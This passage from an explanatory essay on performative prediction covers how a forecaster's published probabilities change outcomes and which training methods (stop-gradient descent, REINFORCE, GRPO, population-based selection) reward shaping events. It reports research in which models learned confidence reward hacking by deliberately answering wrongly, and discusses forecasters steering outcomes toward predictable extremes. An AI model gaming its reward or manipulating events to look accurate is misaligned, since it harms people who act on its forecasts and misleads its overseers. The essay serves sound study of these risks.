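The forecast can also be close to the truth but far from the fixed point. If the slope of f is always below 1 in size, the distance to the single fixed point is at most the limit on the error divided by one minus the largest slope. This limit becomes useless as the slope approaches 1, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no better one exists. In one of their constructions, the only fixed point is 80%. Below it, f has a slope of 0.97, and above it, f stays at 80%. Announcing 80% is perfectly accurate and has an expected log-loss of 0.500. Announcing 1% makes the event's probability 3.4%, so the forecast is off by less than three points, but its expected log-loss is only 0.165.

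For weak influence, both the distortion and the benefit are small. Near a fixed point p*, the best shift in the forecast is roughly

s · p*(1 − p*) · log(p*/(1 − p*)),

and the resulting reduction in expected loss is roughly

½ s² · p*(1 − p*) · [log(p*/(1 − p*))]².

As the slope shrinks, the shift shrinks in proportion to it, and the reduction in expected log-loss shrinks in proportion to its square. If p* is 70% and the slope is 0.01, the best forecast is less than a fifth of a percentage point too high, and it lowers expected log-loss by less than 0.00001. Moving from the 60% fixed point to the 90% one in the bank example lowers it by 0.348. Log-loss gives a forecaster a strong incentive to shape an outcome only when people respond strongly to its forecast.

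Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 1,000 worlds, each with five possible outcomes. For each world, they randomly drew five probability distributions over the outcomes, one for each outcome the forecaster could announce with certainty. If a forecast spread its probability over several outcomes, the resulting distribution was the average of these five, weighted by the forecast probabilities. They then searched for the best forecast under the quadratic score. The search exceeded its two-minute limit in 52 worlds, leaving 948.

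The best forecast had a mean inaccuracy of 0.100 in Euclidean distance, and the middle half of the worlds fell between 0.042 and 0.138. Overstating one outcome's probability by seven percentage points and understating another's by the same amount gives an inaccuracy of about 0.1. The general limit on inaccuracy exceeded the actual value by 0.40 on average in these worlds. Inaccuracy correlated more strongly with the fixed point's distance from equal probabilities (0.41) than with the strength of the influence, measured as the largest rate at which f could move (0.31).

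In these worlds, errors of several points are common when a forecaster has strong influence, knows exactly how people will respond and finds the best forecast. The simulations don't measure how often real forecasters are in that position. The paper's regression lines imply an average influence of about 0.56, which is high. In such a world, announcing "A will certainly happen" leads to a future unrelated to the one that follows "B will certainly happen", and few real forecasts have that much power. The five-outcome simulations also didn't use log-loss. With two outcomes, the largest errors under log-loss are less than half those under the quadratic score, at least for moderate slopes, so 0.100 may be too high an estimate of the error under a language model's loss, even in worlds like these.

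### Influence through a choice of action

A forecast often affects the outcome by changing which action someone takes. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) studies forecasters who state what would happen under each action. These forecasts can remove the circularity, because the chance of success under a given action may not depend on the forecast, but the forecaster can still gain by influencing which action is chosen.

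In an example they adapt from earlier work, a decision-maker picks whichever of two actions has the higher forecast of success. The first succeeds half the time and the second a quarter of the time. An honest forecaster reports 50% and 25%, the decision-maker takes the first action, and the expected log-loss is 0.693. If the forecaster instead reports 20% and 25%, the decision-maker takes the second action. The loss falls to 0.562, because a 25% chance is easier to predict than an even one. (Boeken and colleagues calculate it for the quadratic score, with the same result.)

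Here the forecast for the chosen action is exactly right. The lie halves the decision-maker's chance of success, but no outcome ever contradicts it because it is about the other action, which nobody takes.

Boeken and colleagues also prove that the tested forecast can be wrong. Suppose a decision process takes an action whose outcome is hard to predict whenever the forecast is close to correct, and one whose outcome is easy to predict otherwise. A forecaster then scores better with a wrong forecast, because only wrong forecasts lead to the easy action. From cases like this, they prove that under mild conditions no ordinary scoring rule makes accurate forecasts optimal for every way forecasts might affect the choice of action. These include perverse responses, and the result doesn't rule out special schemes when the decision process is known.

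### When the lowest-loss forecast fulfils itself

Expected log-loss is never negative, and it is zero only when the forecast gives an outcome 100% probability and that outcome is certain to occur. If announcing that a company will definitely fail leads every lender to refuse it credit, and the company then cannot survive, the announcement has zero expected loss and no other forecast can have a lower one. Log-loss therefore favours a fully self-fulfilling prediction in this case. Theorem 2 doesn't contradict this, because it covers only forecasts that give every outcome a nonzero probability.

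When the outcome remains uncertain, it is imprecise to say that log-loss rewards self-fulfilling predictions. The forecast of 77% helps to bring about the event it predicts, but it is still wrong, because the true probability rises only to 72%. The forecast of 67% isn't self-fulfilling, because it pushes the probability up, away from 67%. In both cases the forecaster gives up accuracy to make the outcome more predictable, until a further small change would increase divergence by as much as it reduced entropy. An accurate self-fulfilling forecast has the lowest expected loss only where giving up accuracy in this way would gain nothing.

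A forecaster that knows the response function and compares every possible announcement would reach this result, but a training procedure may not arrive at the same forecast.

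## Does ordinary gradient descent find the lowest-loss prediction or a self-consistent one?

Gradient descent improves a model in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers a computed loss fastest. The result depends on whether that computation includes the forecast's effect on the outcome. Write ℓ(p, q) for the expected log-loss of the forecast p when the event's probability is q. Announcing p makes q equal to f(p), so the derivative of the expected loss has two terms:

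d/dp ℓ(p, f(p)) = ∂ℓ/∂p + f′(p) · ∂ℓ/∂q.

The first term is the change in loss with the outcome's probability held fixed. The second is the change in loss caused by the change in that probability. For log-loss, these are the inaccuracy and influence terms of the derivative in the previous section.

### What a training step leaves out

A training program for live forecasts doesn't know f. It has the forecast p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The derivative of the loss on that one outcome is

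(p − y)/(p(1 − p)).

The program treats y as a constant, although p may have helped cause it. Over many outcomes produced by the same forecast, y averages f(p), so the average gradient is (p − f(p))/(p(1 − p)). This is only the first term of the gradient of the average loss. The missing term accounts for how the outcomes shift with p, and Oesterheld and colleagues describe omitting it as a stop-gradient on the outcome probabilities.

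The earlier response has a fixed point at 70% and an influence slope of 0.25. At a forecast of 70%, the gradient is −1.43 when the event happens and 3.33 when it doesn't. Weighted by 0.7 and 0.3, these cancel, so on average training leaves the forecast unchanged. The full derivative there is −0.21, so a slightly higher forecast would have a lower expected loss. The lowest-loss forecast is about 77%, but if a model started there, the event would happen only 72% of the time. Training would then lower the forecast to 70% and raise its expected loss from 0.603 to 0.611.

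For a neural network, the gradient also includes the effect of each parameter on p, but it still has no term for the effect of p on readers. This analysis assumes that developers compute the loss directly on a probability the network outputs. Methods that compare the scores of whole announcements, including many kinds of reinforcement learning, can include the effect on readers in the gradient.

### Why stable predictions are fixed points

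A prediction p* is stable if no other prediction does better on the outcomes that p* produces:

ℓ(p*, f(p*)) ≤ ℓ(p, f(p*)) for every p.

For a score-maximising prediction, the right-hand side would be ℓ(p, f(p)), because each alternative would face the outcomes that it would itself produce.

If the event's probability is fixed at f(p*), a strictly proper scoring rule gives the best expected score only to the report f(p*). So p* is stable if and only if it is a fixed point of f.

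Oesterheld and colleagues also describe the difference as a game. One player chooses p to score well against q, and the other chooses q to match f(p). If they choose simultaneously, fixed points are the only pairs where neither player would gain by changing their own choice alone. If the first player instead commits to p while anticipating the reply, it chooses the prediction that maximises its score.

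"Stable" is a slightly misleading name. By definition, a model trained on exactly the outcomes of p* would stay at p*, but a model that starts nearby wouldn't necessarily move towards it.

### Repeated refitting and repeated gradient steps

In repeated refitting, developers deploy a forecast, collect the outcomes, fit the best forecast to those outcomes and deploy that one. With enough data, the best fit to the outcomes of pₜ is f(pₜ), so

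pₜ₊₁ = f(pₜ).

Repeated refitting produces the sequence of corrections that seemed endless to early critics of economic forecasting. Near a fixed point with slope s, each refit multiplies the distance to the fixed point by about s, so the sequence converges if it starts close enough and s is strictly between −1 and 1. In the earlier traffic example, the slope was −0.6, so the corrections converge to 0.5.

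Repeated gradient steps move only part of the way towards f(pₜ). Near a fixed point, each step multiplies the distance by

1 − k(1 − s),

where k is the step size divided by p*(1 − p*). For small enough steps, this is between 0 and 1 whenever s is below 1, however negative s may be.

Full refitting and small updates can behave differently when forecasts are strongly self-defeating. Suppose that when an app forecasts a traffic jam with probability p, the actual chance of a jam is 1.25 − 1.5p, cut off at 0 and 1. If each refit sets the forecast to the last observed frequency, a forecast of 0.6 is followed by 0.35, 0.725, 0.1625 and then 1. After that, the app alternates between forecasting a certain jam and a certainly clear road, and is wrong every time. If each update instead moves the forecast a tenth of the way to the observed frequency, the forecasts go 0.6, 0.575, 0.556, 0.542 and continue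 towards 0.5.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with more than two outcomes, small gradient steps that start near a fixed point converge to it if the forecast's influence is below a limit set by the curvature of the score. Under the log score, this limit is only about 0.06 at a fixed point with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so training may also converge when the influence is stronger.

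### In the bank example, the starting point decides

The bank-run function has slopes of 0.4 at 10%, 1.225 at 60% and 0.64 at 90%. By the rules above, the outer two fixed points attract training and the middle one repels it. Suppose the newspaper covers many similar banks, and its developers refit the forecast after each round of outcomes:

| Refits | Starting at 55% | Starting at 65% |
|---|---|---|
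| 0 | 55.0% | 65.0% |
| 5 | 45.4% | 72.1% |
| 10 | 22.3% | 82.7% |
| 15 | 10.4% | 88.7% |
| 20 | 10.0% | 89.9% |

When the forecast p is between 60% and 90%, f(p) is greater than p, so runs happen more often than the newspaper predicted and each refit raises the forecast. Between 10% and 60%, runs happen less often than predicted and each refit lowers it. Small gradient steps move the forecast in the same direction as refitting, but more slowly. Any forecast that starts below 60% converges to 10%, and any that starts above 60% converges to 90%.

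Which of the two forecasts training reaches does not depend on the scoring rule. The quadratic score would lead to the same two, and neither is the forecast of about 97% that has the lowest expected log-loss. Expected log-loss even rises slightly, from 0.691 to 0.693, as training moves the forecast from 55% down to 50%.

A training step may use a single outcome, so chance affects the result. Suppose the forecast starts at exactly 60% and each step moves it 5% of the way to the outcome. A bank run would raise it to 62%, or a quiet week would lower it to 57%. From either point, the average step moves the forecast further from 60%, so the first few outcomes can influence whether the newspaper ends up predicting runs or calm.

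### Is an unchosen fixed point safer?

Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, argue that an oracle that can influence the world is better with a stop-gradient, for two reasons. Its forecasts then match its beliefs, so people can base decisions on them. It also doesn't optimise its choice of fixed point, which depends instead on the starting point and on details of the procedure.

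The reason about accuracy is strong wherever training converges. The reason about selection depends on the alternatives, because unoptimised selection isn't always better. If the newspaper's starting forecast were equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%, training would end at 10% six times in ten, and the average chance of a run would be 42%, compared with 94% under the lowest-loss forecast. But if we swapped "run" and "no run" in the response function, the lowest-loss forecast would give a 6% chance of a run, compared with an average of 58% for training from a random start.

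Treutlein and Hudson rely on the general worry about optimising for a goal that differs from what people want. This worry is stronger for forecasts that describe the future in detail than for a case with two outcomes and three fixed points, which gives an optimiser little to search. With detailed forecasts, a powerful optimiser could search a huge number of self-consistent futures for the most predictable one, which might be extreme in ways that few people would choose.

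The starting point may not be neutral either, because a model's first forecasts reflect its earlier training. A model trained on alarmist coverage of banks might start above 60%, and further training would then make its forecasts accurate by making bank runs common.

Treutlein and Hudson recommend such an oracle only with qualifications. They say it could be safer if its only fixed point is safe, or if a randomly chosen fixed point is likely to be safe, but checking either condition requires knowing a good deal about how people respond. They also warn that an oracle with a stop-gradient might still influence outcomes to find a fixed point, and that a trained model may pursue a different objective on new questions. They think an oracle would be safest if it predicted only things it could not influence.

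### Regret and prediction markets

Two other ways of judging forecasters favour fixed points. Regret is the difference between a forecaster's cumulative score and that of the best competitor. Oesterheld and colleagues score the competitor on the outcomes that the forecaster's own predictions produced. The competitor knows those predictions and how people respond to them, but not how each event will turn out, so its best report is f(pₜ). Under log-loss, the forecaster's average regret is the average divergence between f(pₜ) and pₜ.

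They prove that, under continuity and boundedness conditions, average regret tends to zero exactly when the average forecasting error does. The forecasts need not converge and could keep switching between fixed points. A newspaper that always prints 10% has no regret in the long run, and neither does one that always prints 90%. Other researchers score the competitor on the outcomes that its own predictions would have caused. By that measure, a newspaper that always prints 10% has regret, because printing 97% would have led to a lower loss.

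Oesterheld and colleagues model a prediction market's forecast as an average of the traders' forecasts, weighted by trader size, and the outcome depends on that average. The missing term returns in each trader's derivative, multiplied by the trader's weight w, because the trader has only a fraction w of the influence on the outcome. For log-loss and two outcomes, the trader's error is at most 0.224 × w times the influence slope. With a weight of 1% and a slope of 1, the error is less than a quarter of a percentage point.

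The market forecast is close to a fixed point if every trader is small, but the result doesn't determine which fixed point. With one large trader, the market forecast can be wrong even when the small traders' forecasts are nearly right. The model covers a single round in which everyone knows f, and Oesterheld and colleagues don't show that an equilibrium always exists.

### What retraining converges to when feedback is strong

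Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies outcomes that depend partly on the model and partly on something the model cannot change, which he calls the stable signal. One of his cases uses log-loss. Let h be the log-odds of the announced forecast, log(p/(1 − p)), and suppose the event's true log-odds are

a + bh,

where a is the stable signal and b is the strength of the feedback. Refitting gives hₜ₊₁ = a + bhₜ. If b is between −1 and 1, this converges to a/(1 − b).

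Suppose the event's log-odds equal a plus b times the announced log-odds, with a = 0.5, so the event has a 62% chance when the model announces 50%. With b = 0.5, retraining ends at a forecast of 73%. With b = 0.9, it ends at 99.3%, and the event happens 99.3% of the time. The expected log-loss falls to 0.04, although no step rewarded the model for making the event predictable. Ordinary retraining can therefore produce a strongly self-fulfilling forecast even when there is only one fixed point. If b = 1, the event's log-odds always exceed the announced ones by 0.5, so no forecast strictly between 0 and 100% is stable, and each retraining moves the forecast closer to 100%.

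Hardt proves for squared error that retraining can still converge under much stronger feedback if developers penalise large predictions. His example is predicted watch time on a platform that promotes the videos it expects people to watch. Suppose a video would get one minute of viewing on its quality alone, and each predicted minute adds two more. Retraining without a penalty raises the prediction forever. If a penalty divides each refitted prediction by five, the prediction converges to 20 seconds, but people then watch for 100 seconds.

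The penalty therefore makes retraining converge but makes the predictions less accurate. If the feedback is equally strong for every video, all the predictions are too low by the same factor and still rank the videos by quality. This is what Hardt means when he concludes that retraining recovers the direction of the stable signal but not its size. If the feedback differs between videos, the ranking can also be wrong. A better video that people would watch for 90 seconds whatever the platform predicted would get a prediction of 18 seconds and rank below the first. Even a correct ranking wouldn't be enough for a forecaster whose probabilities people take literally.

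Hardt also shows that developers can calculate the stable log-odds before retraining converges. In his basic model, the ratio of two successive changes in log-odds equals b. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.9, retraining from log-odds of zero gives 0.5 and then 0.95. The changes are 0.5 and 0.45, and their ratio is 0.9, so two refits are enough to calculate the stable log-odds of 5. This works only if the signal and the feedback stay the same from round to round.

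### When stable predictions are absent or hard to find

The 2020 paper that named performative prediction proved that refitting converges to a single stable model if the loss curves enough as the parameters change, its gradient responds smoothly to changes in the data, and the data respond weakly and gradually to the model. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the restrictions on the model's influence "patently false in practice". Doctors, for example, often treat patients whose predicted risk exceeds a cutoff, so a tiny change in the prediction can cause a jump in the outcome.

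If the model's influence on the world has jumps, a stable model may not exist. If the influence is gradual but strong, a stable model exists, but Farina and Perdomo report a proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that finding one can be PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of problems that always have solutions but for which nobody knows a fast general method. Computing a Nash equilibrium is a well-known example. The difficulty applies to models with many parameters. If the model predicts only a single probability and the response is continuous, developers could find a fixed point by repeatedly halving an interval.

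Farina and Perdomo instead let developers choose at random among several models each time they make predictions. Such a mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the outcomes the mixture produced. Farina and Perdomo show that if the loss is convex in the parameters, developers can get as close to stability as they like, however people respond.

Their method repeatedly deploys a model and measures the average gradient on the outcomes that model produces. This is the same stop-gradient used in ordinary training. Each time, the method uses the gradient to rule out a large part of the remaining parameter space. After enough deployments, a separate calculation assigns a probability to each model tried.

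In the earlier traffic app example, where the jam probability jumps at a forecast of 0.5, refitting alternates forever between 0.2 and 0.9. If the developers instead keep halving the interval, they first announce 0.5, which produces too few jams, then 0.25, which produces too many, then 0.375, and so on. Ten deployments narrow the range to between 0.499 and 0.5. If the app then mixes these two forecasts in the same three-to-four ratio as before, no single forecast would have done noticeably better.

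For a model with d parameters and a permitted error of ε, the number of deployments needed grows roughly as d log(1/ε). With earlier methods, it grew as a power of 1/ε. Making the result ten times more precise therefore adds a fixed number of deployments instead of multiplying them. Farina and Perdomo also prove that, when ε is small, no method can do much better in the worst case. They focus on deployments because a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year.

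If the influence is weak enough for the older theory to apply, averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture gives a single stable model. The guarantee doesn't cover large neural networks, whose losses are not convex in their parameters. Farina and Perdomo construct a non-convex loss for which every mixture falls short of stability by at least 0.25. Even for a small model, the number of deployments could be very large, because it is proportional to d.

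The traffic app's mixture is accurate only on average. Someone who knew which of the two figures the app had printed could give the correct probability for each day, with an average log-loss of 0.425 compared with the app's 0.694.

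## Which training and selection methods reward a forecaster for shaping outcomes?

Ordinary gradient descent leaves out a forecast's influence because it treats the outcome as a constant. It also can't directly train a language model that reasons in words and then writes "72%", because the choice of words isn't differentiable. Developers usually train such forecasters by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The reward is the forecast's score once the outcome is known. If publishing "72%" helped make the event predictable, that also raises the reward.

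### How reinforcement learning brings back the outcome term

Let π(a) be the probability that the model writes the forecast a, and let R be the log score that a receives. A basic method called REINFORCE changes the model's parameters by

η (R − b) ∇ log π(a),

where η is the step size and b is a baseline, an estimate of the usual reward. Forecasts that score above the baseline become more likely. Averaged over forecasts and outcomes, the change is

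−η Σₐ L(a) ∇π(a),

where L(a) is the expected log-loss of announcing a, with its effect on the event included. The baseline drops out of the average as long as it doesn't depend on the forecast or its outcome.

If the model's forecasts cluster tightly around a central value m, reinforcement learning moves m in the direction −L′(m), which includes the influence term that ordinary gradient descent leaves out. In the earlier example with a fixed point at 70% and an influence slope of 0.25, it would therefore push the forecast from 70% towards 77%, where the expected loss is lowest. Treutlein and Hudson point out that Q-learning, which estimates the reward of each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest estimate, has the same target.

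REINFORCE can reward an influence that nobody has measured or noticed, because it uses the log-probability of the model's own words, which developers can calculate exactly. The training program doesn't need information about how people respond. *Performative gradient descent*, a method from Izzo and colleagues, also keeps the outcome term. According to *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025), however, this method multiplies the loss by the rate at which the outcome's log-probability changes with the model's parameters, and developers have to estimate that rate.

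However, it can only reinforce forecasts that the model writes. In the bank example, a model whose forecasts cluster around 10% would settle near 5.5% and never write 97%, which has a lower expected loss.

### When several forecasts share one outcome

The choice of baseline can remove the reward for influence. Developers train many recent forecasters with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several forecasts for the same question and subtracts the group's average reward, the baseline, from each forecast's reward. If developers publish one of these forecasts and score the whole group against the outcome, the published forecast affects every score.

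Suppose a model is equally likely to forecast a 60% or a 90% chance of a bank run. Both forecasts are fixed points, meaning that publishing either one makes the actual chance of a run match it.

| Published forecast | Chance of a run | Expected log-loss of "60%" | Expected log-loss of "90%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.673 | 0.984 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.551 | 0.325 |

With a baseline that doesn't depend on the outcome, training compares the loss of each forecast when it is the published one: 0.673 for "60%" and 0.325 for "90%". It therefore favours "90%", because runs are then easier to predict. With a group baseline, training compares the two forecasts within a row. Whichever one the newspaper published wins, by 0.311 in the upper row and 0.226 in the lower. If the newspaper publishes each equally often, "60%" comes out slightly ahead. (Under the quadratic score, usually called the Brier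 score when applied to forecasts, the two margins are equal and cancel.)

The group baseline cancels the benefit of a more predictable outcome because all the forecasts in the group share that benefit. When the sampled forecasts are close together, only the ordinary gradient remains, and it is zero on average at fixed points. Treutlein and Hudson's point about policy gradients therefore depends on the baseline and on whether competing forecasts are scored against the same outcome or each against its own.

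### Models scored on their own answers

When a language model answers a question and states its confidence, each sampled answer has its own outcome, right or wrong. The model controls that outcome directly because it chooses the answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) studies rewards that consist of a score for the stated confidence plus a point if the answer is correct.

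Suppose the model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right. With the log score, giving that answer and reporting 50% confidence has an expected reward of 0.5 for correctness minus 0.693 for the score, or −0.193. Giving an answer that is certain to be wrong, with confidence near zero, has a reward of about zero. The wrong answer has the higher expected reward whenever the best answer's chance of being right, p, is below about 65%. With the Brier score, the honest report has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p², which is never below zero, so a deliberately wrong answer never has a higher expected reward. Damani and colleagues prove this and show that other bounded scores can also remove the incentive to answer wrongly if the reward for correctness is large enough.

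A 7-billion-parameter model was trained with GRPO and the Brier version of the reward on questions that require combining facts from several passages. Its accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for training on correctness alone. Its calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate) was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for training on correctness alone.

In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked for confidence reward hacking, in which a model gains reward by answering wrongly with low confidence. They classify log-loss as hackable, both alone and added to a correctness reward. Adding a Brier score to a correctness reward is also hackable if the Brier score's weight is too high. At twice the weight of the correctness reward, a wrong answer earns more expected reward than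 the best answer when the best answer has less than an even chance of being right. Tan and colleagues report that models trained with hackable rewards learned to answer some questions wrongly with low confidence, on datasets that researchers use in practice.

This is direct evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a language model to make an outcome worse because the worse outcome is easier to predict. But the behavior is unusually easy to learn in this setting, because the model completely controls whether its answer is right and gets the reward almost immediately. A published forecast usually has a much weaker effect on the event, so its effect on the reward would be harder to separate during training from that of everything else that influences the event.

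### Forecasters trained on resolved questions

Most language-model forecasters so far have had no such opportunity. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each question they chose a random date while the market was open and gave the model headlines from before that date. The reward was minus the Brier score. In a second set of runs they added about 100,000 machine-generated questions. They then tested the models on 1,265 later questions:

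| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

In a simulation, the trained model's bets made a profit of $52 on a cost of $433, although its forecasts were less accurate overall than the market's.

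Turtel and colleagues trained their model on questions about events that were already over. They call the training "online" because it went through the questions once, in date order, and revealed each answer after the forecast. Whatever the model wrote about a 2024 election, the stored answer stayed the same, so the response function was flat for every question. With a flat response function, reinforcement learning on a strictly proper score rewards only accuracy.

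Later projects also used past events. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), a guest post by the forecasting company Mantic, describes training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions with known answers. Mantic reports that the model's score on a forecasting tournament rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models Mantic tested. The tournament rescales the log score so that 50% forecasts get 0 and perfect ones get 100, so average log-loss fell from about 0.43 to 0.38. Mantic used the Brier score as the reward because training was less stable with the log score, possibly because the log score has no lower limit. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025) describes training on questions made from old news articles, with a reward that combines accuracy and an adapted Brier score. *Reinforcement Learning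 for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) used events that happened after the models' training data ended.

The move from log-loss to the Brier score matters if such systems ever train on events they can influence, because the forecast that scores best can be further from the truth under the Brier score than under log-loss, as the earlier comparison showed.

These experiments also show that exaggerated forecasts can come from the way training scales rewards. Standard GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. When Turtel and colleagues used it without safeguards, 39.3% of the forecasts were within ten points of 0% or 100%. Without the division, the share was 7.9%. With two samples, the division always gives +1 to the better forecast and −1 to the worse one, however large the difference. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 100%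 beats one of 70% seven times in ten, and its much larger losses the other three times count no more than its wins. Overconfidence in a trained forecaster is therefore weak evidence that it has learned to influence events.

### Training on events that haven't happened yet

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on live questions. Each evening, the system collected 500 questions expected to resolve by the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would fall in a given range. The models searched the web and made forecasts. The following evening, the system computed Brier rewards for the stored forecasts, discarding questions whose answers it couldn't yet find. Over eight days of training, the models' accuracy and calibration generally improved.

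FutureWorld's models make their forecasts before the answers exist, so influence is possible in principle. But some outcomes, such as the temperature in Dallas, can't be influenced by any forecast. For others, such as bank runs, training could reward influence only if people saw the forecasts and acted on them. Even then, FutureWorld uses GRPO with four forecasts per question, all scored on the same outcome, so the group baseline would remove most of the reward for making events predictable. Turtel and colleagues' most accurate model used a different method, ReMax, with a learned baseline. If developers used that method on live questions and published the forecasts, the reward for influence would remain.

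### How selection can reveal a hidden incentive

Developers also choose between models, and that choice can reward influence even if the training of each model doesn't. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied systems that change the data they will later receive. They call an incentive "hidden" if a learner could perform better by behaving a certain way but its training method wouldn't lead it to learn to do so.

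The first test is a prediction task with two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes exactly zero at the next step. This makes the current prediction less accurate but the next step easier to predict. Ordinary gradient descent almost never learned this strategy, because each update depends only on the current error.

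Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts their settings, such as the learning rate. A learner that happens to make its own task easier gets a lower loss, so the selection step copies it. Larger populations and shorter intervals between selections made this behavior more common.

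The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point now but loses a full point on the next move, so cooperating represents giving up reward now for a more favourable future. Krueger and colleagues trained the learners to consider only the immediate reward, so the intended behaviour was to defect. Plain REINFORCE learned to defect, but population-based training with large populations often produced cooperation.

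Selection favored cooperation even when it followed every move, before cooperating could raise the learner's later rewards. Krueger and colleagues think this happens because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous move, so cooperators tend to have higher current rewards. They supported this explanation with Q-learning, which involved no population or selection. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time, because its own habits linked its current move to its previous one.

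The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner makes its environment easier, the benefit goes to the rival that occupies it next. Influence therefore gives a learner no advantage over its competitors, much as with a group baseline and a shared outcome. Context swapping brought the results of both tests close to those without selection, but cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and selection at every step.

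It did not work well in the third experiment, a simulated news service. In the simulation, showing users a type of article increases their interest in it, and users who dislike what they see visit less often. With population-based training of 20 recommenders, accuracy rose faster, but who used the service and what they liked also changed faster. At equal accuracy, selection led to larger changes only when accuracy was above 60%, and to smaller changes when accuracy was low. The simulation is built so that recommendations change users, so the experiment shows only that selection can amplify such changes.

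*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) uses the same simulation to test another remedy, an objective that leaves out the reward a recommender gains by changing its users. Users' tastes changed less under this objective. The experiment also shows that a recommender with no incentive to change people can still be unsafe, because its recommendations may affect them anyway.

Krueger and colleagues' experiments show that selection can undo the protection a short-sighted training method gives against learning to shape outcomes, but not how often this happens with real forecasters. The experiments used small learners whose influence was built into the setup, and none measured log-loss.

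### A company that keeps its best forecaster

Suppose a company gives different forecasters to newspapers in different cities and keeps the one with the lowest average log-loss. Each city's readers respond only to their own newspaper. One forecaster gives every bank a 60% chance of a run, and another gives every bank a 90% chance. Under the bank-run response, both are accurate. The company will probably keep the second because its average loss is 0.348 lower, even if nobody there knows that its forecasts caused the extra runs. After about 16 banks in each city, that difference is twice its standard error.

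Small distortions are much harder to select for. With a fixed point of 70% and a slope of 0.25, the best forecast is 77%, but its average log-loss is only 0.008 lower than that of the honest 70% forecast. The company would need about 27,000 events per forecaster for that difference to reach twice its standard error. Reinforcement learning faces similar noise, so both methods are far more likely to favor a large influence on outcomes than a slight exaggeration.

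Testing all the forecasters on the same events removes the advantage of making events predictable, but it can favour whichever forecaster is already in use, simply because readers have responded to its forecasts. In the table above, if the newspaper prints 60% and the company tests the 90% forecaster in the background, the 90% forecaster has a loss of 0.984, against 0.673 for the 60% forecaster. If the newspaper prints 90% and the company tests the 60% forecaster, the 60% forecaster has a loss of 0.551, against 0.325 for the 90% forecaster.

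### Hudson's four routes

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists four ways a forecaster could come to shape outcomes even if its developers don't intentionally optimise its influence on them. One is selection outside gradient descent, through population-based training or competition between companies. Krueger and colleagues' experiments support the case for population-based training in simple settings. The bank calculation shows that competition between companies can also create this pressure, but measuring it would require data on how companies choose forecasters and how much those forecasters affect events.

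Hudson also lists training by a process other than gradient-based updates, but cites no example. Krueger and colleagues' Q-learning runs are arguably the closest evidence, because Q-learning keeps running averages of rewards and the agents still learned to invest in their own future. Reinforcement learning by policy gradients doesn't fit neatly into Hudson's list, because it is a gradient method and developers who use it to improve accuracy may include the outcome term unintentionally. The results on confidence reward hacking make policy-gradient training one of the better-supported methods.

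A model could also search over possible forecasts and compare their expected scores, either because developers built in the search or because training produced it. Hudson cites theoretical work for the second possibility. Ordinary training on live outcomes would tend to correct such a model if its forecasts were inaccurate, but not if it always chose the most predictable of several fixed points, because the average gradient is zero at each of them.

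The last route Hudson describes needs no live training. A model trained only on historical data might learn to seek good scores in general. Once it is in use and can tell that people act on its forecasts, it might then choose forecasts for their influence. Hudson supports this with research on how trained systems generalise to new situations. As with training on a fixed corpus, a low loss on past events can't rule out this behaviour.

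## What might a corpus-trained model do when people act on its forecasts?

A model trained only on a fixed corpus gets no reward for influencing events, but people can still read its forecasts and act on them. Suppose a popular financial site asks such a model for the probability that a company's share price will be higher in a year. If the site published nothing, the probability would be 60%. Once it publishes a forecast p, investors buy or sell in response, and the probability becomes

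f(p) = 0.35 + 0.5p.

The model could treat its influence in at least three ways. It could ignore that influence and give the probability that would hold if nobody saw a forecast. It could look for a fixed point, meaning a forecast that is still accurate after people react to it. Or it could give the prediction that maximises its score, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

| How the model treats its influence | Published forecast | Actual probability | Expected log-loss |
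|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 60% | 65% | 0.653 |
| Looks for a fixed point | 70% | 70% | 0.611 |
| Minimises expected log-loss | 90% | 80% | 0.545 |

### Why historical text fits all three

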